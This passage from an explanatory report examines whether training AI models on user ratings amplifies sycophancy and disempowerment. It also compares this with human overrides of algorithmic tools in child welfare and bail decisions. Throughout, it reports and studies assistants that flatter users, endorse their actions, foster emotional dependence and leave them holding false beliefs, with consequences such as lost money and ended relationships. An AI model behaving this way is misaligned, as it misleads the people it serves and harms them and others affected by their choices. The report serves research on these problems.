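Approval was again above average where users had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average where something had visibly gone wrong and users regretted acting on Claude's guidance, for instance by sending a message it had drafted.

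That second result is partly due to the method. The grading instructions counted an action only if the user blamed the assistant's influence and expressed regret, so those users were unlikely to be pleased. The first result is more informative. In the December sample, most people who had taken up a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, and some had already ended relationships or lost money because of it. Users can report this kind of harm with a thumbs-down only if they discover the mistake and come back to rate the conversation.

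Still, higher approval for risky conversations doesn't prove that users prefer risky responses. Suppose people who depend heavily on Claude give a thumbs-up to 90% of their conversations, risky or not, while everyone else does so for 79%. If most risky conversations involve the dependent users, risky conversations will be rated above average even if nobody prefers risky responses to careful ones. Training needs a comparison between different responses to the same person, and the researchers had no data on how these users would have rated a more careful reply.

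### Why flagged conversations became more common in 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also grew over the period, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. A retraining loop that rewarded such conversations would produce a rise like this, but so would several other things, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

People brought more personal problems to Claude, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in an assistant. New models may have behaved differently, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rate rose over several months rather than all at once on release day.

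The people who give ratings may have changed too. As models improve, fewer users have a reason to complain about broken code, so other conversations make up more of the rated sample. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the total in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the missing complaints had disappeared and nothing else had changed, every other kind of conversation would have grown by only about a tenth as a share of the total. From May to June 2025, thumbs-down ratings fell only slightly, from 18.5% to 17.7%. Fewer complaints therefore seem unlikely to explain the sharp increase by themselves, although the mix of people who rate can change a lot without affecting the overall percentage of thumbs-down ratings.

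The researchers also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how often its conversations were flagged. For mental health, the correlation was 0.92. This doesn't show that disempowering responses attract users, because any two quantities that rise through the same year will correlate strongly, whatever made them rise.

### What happened when a preference model chose the responses

Ratings can cause drift only if the training signal favours the responses in question. The researchers tested whether one of the signals used to train Claude-like models does so. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which a poor reply could mislead the user or take over a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and a standard preference model (also called a reward model) selected the highest-scoring one from samples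 of different sizes.

Picking from a larger sample selects more strongly for responses that the preference model scores highly. If the model had favoured disempowering responses, as users' thumbs ratings seemed to, the share of disempowering responses should have risen with the sample size. It did not change substantially.

At least one realistic preference model did not reproduce users' preference for disempowering responses. This weakens the simple account of drift, in which users favour such responses, the preference model learns to score them highly, and training produces more of them. But the model didn't discourage these responses either, so a company couldn't rely on it for protection against them.

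The result has limits in both directions. Developers had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, whereas the one in Meta's live test learned from users' heart reactions alone, so a company that relied more heavily on raw ratings might get a different result. Choosing the best of 32 responses is also milder than a long run of reinforcement learning, which can produce behaviour the original model almost never showed. A flat average could also conceal opposite effects on different people, as Williams and colleagues found in their simulations. On the other hand, the researchers admit that their grader was noisy, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference.

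### What people prefer in controlled experiments

An experiment can supply the comparison missing from usage data. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then asked 800 Americans to talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past, and randomly assigned whether the chatbot took their side.

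People whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. Yet they rated the responses about half a point higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in written scenarios, had similar results. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the advice came from a person instead of an AI changed people's judgements of the quarrel.

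The live experiment's weak point is its comparison group. The second chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that sided with users with one that condemned them, and people may have disliked the second more than they liked the first. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and add that people often took neutral replies as agreement anyway.

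*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. The preference for agreement therefore held in a fairer comparison that included a neutral chatbot, although almost half of the participants wanted something else. Those who chose the agreeing chatbot were more likely than others to say they did so because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

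In a separate three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but a thumbs-up at the end of a chat couldn't reveal it.

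Another of their experiments is in some tension with Cheng and colleagues' findings. Among 1,099 people, compared with a neutral conversation, a single conversation with sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. This suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. It isn't a failed replication, because the two teams asked different questions.

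### Whether more flattery earns more approval

A loop that rewards agreement would keep pushing only for as long as more agreement brought better ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, several sets of instructions and compared the results with its ordinary behaviour. These are three of their four versions:

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy after the user pushed back |
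|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the most sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so the accurate version had no measurable practical benefit.

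If these results hold, training on ratings would push an accurate assistant to agree with users as much as the ordinary model does, but no more, because further agreement would not improve its ratings. But each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for flattery. A company with millions of ratings can train on differences far too small to show up among 50 people.

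The kind of flattery also matters. In the experiments behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less, while those who found it more excited trusted it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. This fits the reaction to GPT-4o, whose praise was too blatant for many people. Training on approval might therefore remove obsequiousness but leave uncritical agreement, which users don't seem to mind.

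### Whether it is paternalistic to overrule users

Treating these ratings as errors assumes that somebody else knows better than the user. A test conversation in *Who's in Charge?* shows why that assumption is uncomfortable. At one in the afternoon, a tired user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the assistant to decide for them. Both responses shown advise eating first and then going back to the report. One gives firm orders, which the grader marked as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it at 0.84. The other leaves the decision to the user and scored −0.14. If the usual formula for converting scores into preferences applies, people would be expected to prefer the orders about 73% of the time, and it is hard to say that they would be wrong.

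The researchers largely accept this point. Adults sometimes choose to defer, as patients do with doctors, and the researchers count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that go against the person's values. They write that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, even with good intentions. A company that discards a thumbs-up because its classifier flagged the exchange could be accused of the same thing.

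Some people value validation and can explain why. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied users' own discussions of ChatGPT. Some stopped trusting its judgement when they realised it would praise anything, but others described it as emotional support they could get. A person who can't afford a therapist may reasonably prefer an overly kind chatbot to no help at all.

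The objection is strongest when users know what they are choosing, but in the experiments they mostly didn't. Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues did not label their three chatbots. An experiment that labelled one of them "agrees with you whatever you say" would better test whether people knowingly want agreement.

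People also have more than one preference. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often wanted from AI. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. A company that gives those later judgements more weight than an earlier thumbs-up is still deferring to the user.

A rating used for training also affects people other than the user who gave it. A company can let the tired user have firm orders without using that user's rating to make its assistant bossier with everyone. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, which would let people ask for a style openly. A company would still have to decide how its assistant should respond to someone who asks it to confirm a delusion, and separate settings don't make that decision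 easier.

An assistant's replies can also affect other people, who have no say in which replies the user prefers. Cheng and colleagues examined the messages that participants wrote to the person they had quarrelled with. Of the participants who had received critical replies from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

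## Checks that do not depend on the loop's own data

Cheng and colleagues found part of the harm from sycophancy in messages that people wrote to someone else, which no rating would have captured. Corrections in courts and child-welfare agencies have also often come from outside the training data, through a worker who ignored the score, a hospital record or a lawsuit. AI companies have some equivalent of each, but it is usually weaker.

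### Screeners who received wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its hotline screeners a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. A software fault turned some inputs into zeros, so screeners saw scores that were usually close to correct but sometimes far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treats the fault as an experiment that nobody could ethically have run on purpose. For each of 11,802 calls, the data include the displayed score, the score the tool should have displayed, and the screener's decision.

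Screeners treated calls with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the display blindly. Among calls displayed as 11 to 15, they sent a caseworker to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and to around 30% of the rest. The tool also marked the calls it rated riskiest as mandatory investigations, which a screener could skip only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls marked this way, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

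Most of these corrections look good. In the 11-to-15 band, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers belong to the same agency as the screeners, so this isn't a fully independent check. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly discounted them only at the top of the scale.

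The screeners could do this because they could still see the county's original records and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. They also suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. The staff seem to have compensated for the fault, call by call, without knowing it existed. Overrides can therefore limit the damage from a bad model without alerting anyone to the problem.

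Overrides also help with selective labels. Screeners investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, and each visit produced an outcome for a family that nobody would have visited based on the score alone. This is a kind of exploration, but screeners picked the calls that worried them, so the outcomes don't represent low-scoring families in general.

### Overrides and racial disparities

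A second Allegheny study asked whether screeners made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. Cheng and others published it in 2022, and the county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran everything. These are the shares of children whose calls led to an investigation, where screeners had a choice:

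| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row assumes that the county would investigate every high-scoring call, but it doesn't have enough staff to do so. A stricter cut-off, at the level for mandatory investigations, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points, so the finding that screeners' decisions were less disparate than the tool's holds. Screeners prevented the wider gap that full automation would have created, but the table also shows that the existing gap barely changed after the county introduced the tool.

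The tool was more accurate than the screeners using it in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%), but less accurate in the rerun with the new data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data which is more accurate.

Judges' overrides have a worse record. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature began recommending no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate in these groups by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

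Judges also followed the advice more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just covered by the recommendation with riskier ones that weren't, before and after the law. The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get such bail, but the gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice.

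Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime.

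Judges can have good reasons to depart from a score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges systematically deviated from a Virginia sentencing tool, and that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges spared many of them by deviating from it. A judge may see youth as a reason for mercy even if it predicts reoffending.

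The power to overrule a model is useful to the extent that the person has relevant information the model lacks. The Allegheny screeners had heard the phone call and could look up the family's file, while many of the judges had little to add except a hunch.

### When experts' agreement replaces a missing outcome

Screeners' agreement, which the earlier Allegheny analysis used to find where a model went wrong, can also supply labels for calls that nobody investigates. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, do this even though only one screener handles each call:

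1. They train a model to predict the probability $\hat{f}(x)$ that a screener would investigate call $x$.
2. They keep the calls where the prediction is nearly certain, meaning that $\hat{f}(x) < \delta$ or $\hat{f}(x) > 1 - \delta$ for some small $\delta$, such as 0.05.
3. They estimate how each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more, and drop the calls where a few people drive the result.
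4. For the remaining calls, the screeners' usual decision becomes the label. All other calls keep their recorded outcome.

The third step matters because a screener who always works nights may be the only one who handles a certain type of call, and her habits would then look like a consensus. On child-welfare data, the method identified calls that screeners consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained on foster-placement outcomes did not. It significantly improved precision on those calls.

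Suppose that every screener in a county believes divorced parents report each other out of spite, and ignores 97% of such calls. The method would label those children as safe. No screener stands out, so the third step removes nothing, and the children in the ignored calls never receive the visit that could prove the screeners wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues accept that the data alone can't reveal a shared error. They propose comparing the labels across demographic groups, which may raise suspicion of one but can't confirm it. In a real example, the weaker bail judges tended to give too much weight to an out-of-state address, and a model trained on their agreement would have learned to do the same.

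When AI companies have clinicians judge an assistant's responses, they rely on the clinicians agreeing with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes psychiatrists and psychologists reviewing more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress and agreeing on 71–77% of them. If half of the responses were bad, two clinicians who guessed at random would agree on 50%, so the reported rate is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare two models, but a company would need to find the clear-cut cases before using one clinician's verdict as a label.

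### Testers, written rules and OpenAI's promises

Clinicians and expert testers are an AI assistant's closest equivalent to hotline screeners, but they intervene at a different point. A screener can reject one score and leave the tool running. The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o could act on their concern only by persuading the company to hold back the whole model, even though its test results looked good.

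Written rules didn't stop that update either. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. A rule about behaviour works as a check only if someone measures compliance and can stop a release over the result.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an opt-in trial phase, and publish known limitations with each update.

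OpenAI has done some of this. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In October, the company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard release tests. It also revised the Model Spec to make clear that the assistant should respect users' real-world relationships and not affirm ungrounded beliefs linked to distress.

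GPT-5 improved greatly on the new tests, which OpenAI grades with language models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between the August and October versions, and the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. These scores imply 95% and 90% fewer failures. In real conversations, OpenAI estimated reductions of about 80% and 65% over the same period. Clinicians, who used GPT-4o as the baseline, found 42% and 39% fewer undesired responses. All three measures show improvement, but it looks smaller the further the measure is from OpenAI's automated tests.

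A harder case for the promise about blocking launches came in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, includes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad responses over a long conversation. On self-harm, the larger new model scored 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, which means the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but launched anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live tests. It said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

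That decision can reasonably be defended. The test is deliberately hard, the new model still beat the version from May (0.852), and a separate self-harm test found no significant change. The live test also examined responses, which is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But live tests are poor at detecting rare failures. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a live test covers a million messages for each model, about 500 of them relevant. If the old model responded badly to 1% of those, it would fail five times. A new model that was twice as bad would fail ten times, and that difference is hard to tell from chance. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would not let good live results settle such a question, but it apparently did so here.

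The report has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't check.

Many of OpenAI's tests also start from the loop's own data, because it builds them around difficult real conversations in which its existing models fell short. This makes the tests realistic, but they can contain only the kinds of failure that somebody noticed. For example, one test of factual errors uses conversations that users had flagged as wrong. This is a sensible way to use complaints, but the test will miss any mistake that users believed.

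### Outcomes recorded by someone else

Lum and Isaac needed a separate estimate of drug use, from a national health survey, to argue that Oakland's drug records were skewed. Victimisation surveys like Bogotá's provide such estimates for other crimes. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews roughly 240,000 people a year about crimes against them and whether they told the police. In recent years, victims said they had reported fewer than half of the violent crimes. The answers don't depend on where officers patrol or who tends to call the police, though some victims won't tell an interviewer either.

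Child welfare has a stronger example. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tool similar to Allegheny's, with a sample of 4,681. The teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some reported families but not for others. The trial measured hospital admissions, which the agency neither recorded nor decided on. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

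The tool might have appeared to do nothing in the agency's own data, because teams didn't investigate more of the families with high scores. But they shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, which let them focus more on what had changed. An evaluation that measured foster placements, or how often teams followed the score, could have missed the benefit. Hospital records are imperfect too, since some injuries are accidents and some hurt children never see a doctor, but random assignment should spread those cases evenly between the two groups.

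Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool halved disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the fall in injuries, because they weren't statistically significant and only 4% of the children were Black.

### Trials of assistants and people's well-being

For assistants, the nearest equivalent is a trial that follows users and asks about their lives rather than about the chatbot. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of nine ways, combining text or one of two voices with different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The assigned differences had smaller and more mixed effects, and there was no group without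 a chatbot.

In a larger trial the same year, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in the UK talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75% later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had no higher well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial in 2026 came closest to testing what training on approval does. It found slightly lower social satisfaction among users of the sycophantic chatbot.

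These trials can detect common, moderate effects, but they are much too small to detect the pattern that Williams and colleagues found in simulation, in which training harms the few users who give gameable feedback. If 2% of users give such feedback, Fang and colleagues' sample contained about 20 of them, or about two for each way of using ChatGPT.

Recommender operators can study larger groups for longer by using a long-term holdout, which can reveal slow effects that a two-week test can't. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. Five years later, Huszár and colleagues compared the two groups. The group without ranking had nearly two million active accounts. They found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

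An AI company could do something similar by training two versions of its assistant that differ only in whether users' ratings count towards the reward, then keeping a random 1% of users on the version without them for a year. With a million people in each group, a harm that affects one person in a thousand would occur about 1,000 times per group, and a doubling would be obvious. Keeping people on an outdated model would be unpopular, so the company would have to update both versions in parallel, which is expensive. It would also have to compare the groups using data from outside the loop, which rules out thumbs ratings and return visits. Surveys of a random sample would be better, and hospital or employment records, used with people's consent, would be better still.

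### Withdrawn tools

Outsiders have sometimes ended a feedback loop without proving that it was amplifying its own errors. In 2019, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department reviewed its use of PredPol and couldn't determine whether the software reduced crime, partly because of problems with the data. Activists had campaigned against it for years. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget. The Markup could later analyze PredPol's forecasts only because the data was on an unsecured server.

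Oregon stopped using its child-welfare screening tool in 2022, weeks after news reports about racial disparities in the Allegheny tool, which had inspired it. The reports drew on the research that Stapleton and colleagues reran, so a study of Allegheny County's data contributed to Oregon's decision. That decision may have been a mistake. Grimon and Mills' trial suggests that such tools can protect children when staff keep their discretion, and they mention Oregon as a reason for more evaluation.

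Independent tests can also correct a vendor's claims without ending the product's use. Liu and colleagues cite outside evaluations of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

### What outsiders can inspect at AI companies

In late 2026, an outsider's view of an assistant depends on who they are:

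| | Can usually inspect | Can't usually inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own conversations and privacy settings | Whether a rating changed the model, or how it answers other people |
| Independent researchers | Responses to their own test prompts, published safety reports, conversations that volunteers share | Ratings, reward models and most real conversations |
| Regulators and courts | Internal records that they have the legal power to demand | Whatever falls outside the demand, or was never recorded |

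Allegheny County gave researchers far more than this. They had records of calls, scores, decisions and placements for thousands of children, held on a secure university server. When the county disputed their data, they reran the analysis and, two days after receiving the corrected files, published the old and new numbers side by side. They also published their code.

Outsiders can't do that with an AI company's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log, which OpenAI used on 22 September to report that a misconfiguration had affected the model's scores on a health test. Publishing the correction was good practice, but it came from OpenAI itself, and readers can't rerun the tests that draw on private conversations. Privacy is a real obstacle, though counties have found ways to share equally sensitive files.

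The large study of Claude's thumbs ratings exists because Anthropic's own researchers took part. A company can decline to do or publish such research. The 42 attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI don't depend on its goodwill, but they acted more than a year after the GPT-4o update. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal way to get data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The law applies more clearly to the biggest recommender systems than to assistants.

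### Who has a reason to object

Keith White was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and that he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant in that position knows what was decided and who decided it. He has lost his freedom and perhaps his job, and he can ask a lawyer to challenge the decision. Such challenges can change the whole system. *Judging Risk* notes that a federal appeals court upheld an order finding the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, unconstitutional.

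Appeals catch only mistaken decisions to act against someone. A family that the child-welfare hotline wrongly ignores often never learns that anyone reported it, and the child is in no position to complain. Defendants don't appeal their own release either, but courts learn about wrongful releases from the crimes that follow. Appeals and crime reports together therefore reveal both wrongful detentions and wrongful releases, though unevenly.

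Complaints about an assistant come mostly from users whose questions it refuses, because they know about the refusal and may resent it. A user it flatters feels he has received good advice. To complain, he would have to discover that the advice was wrong and accept that he was taken in, and even then his loss would be less obvious than the loss of 83 days.

Users may even defend the model that flatters them. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it available after many users protested. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the company withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, amid lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.
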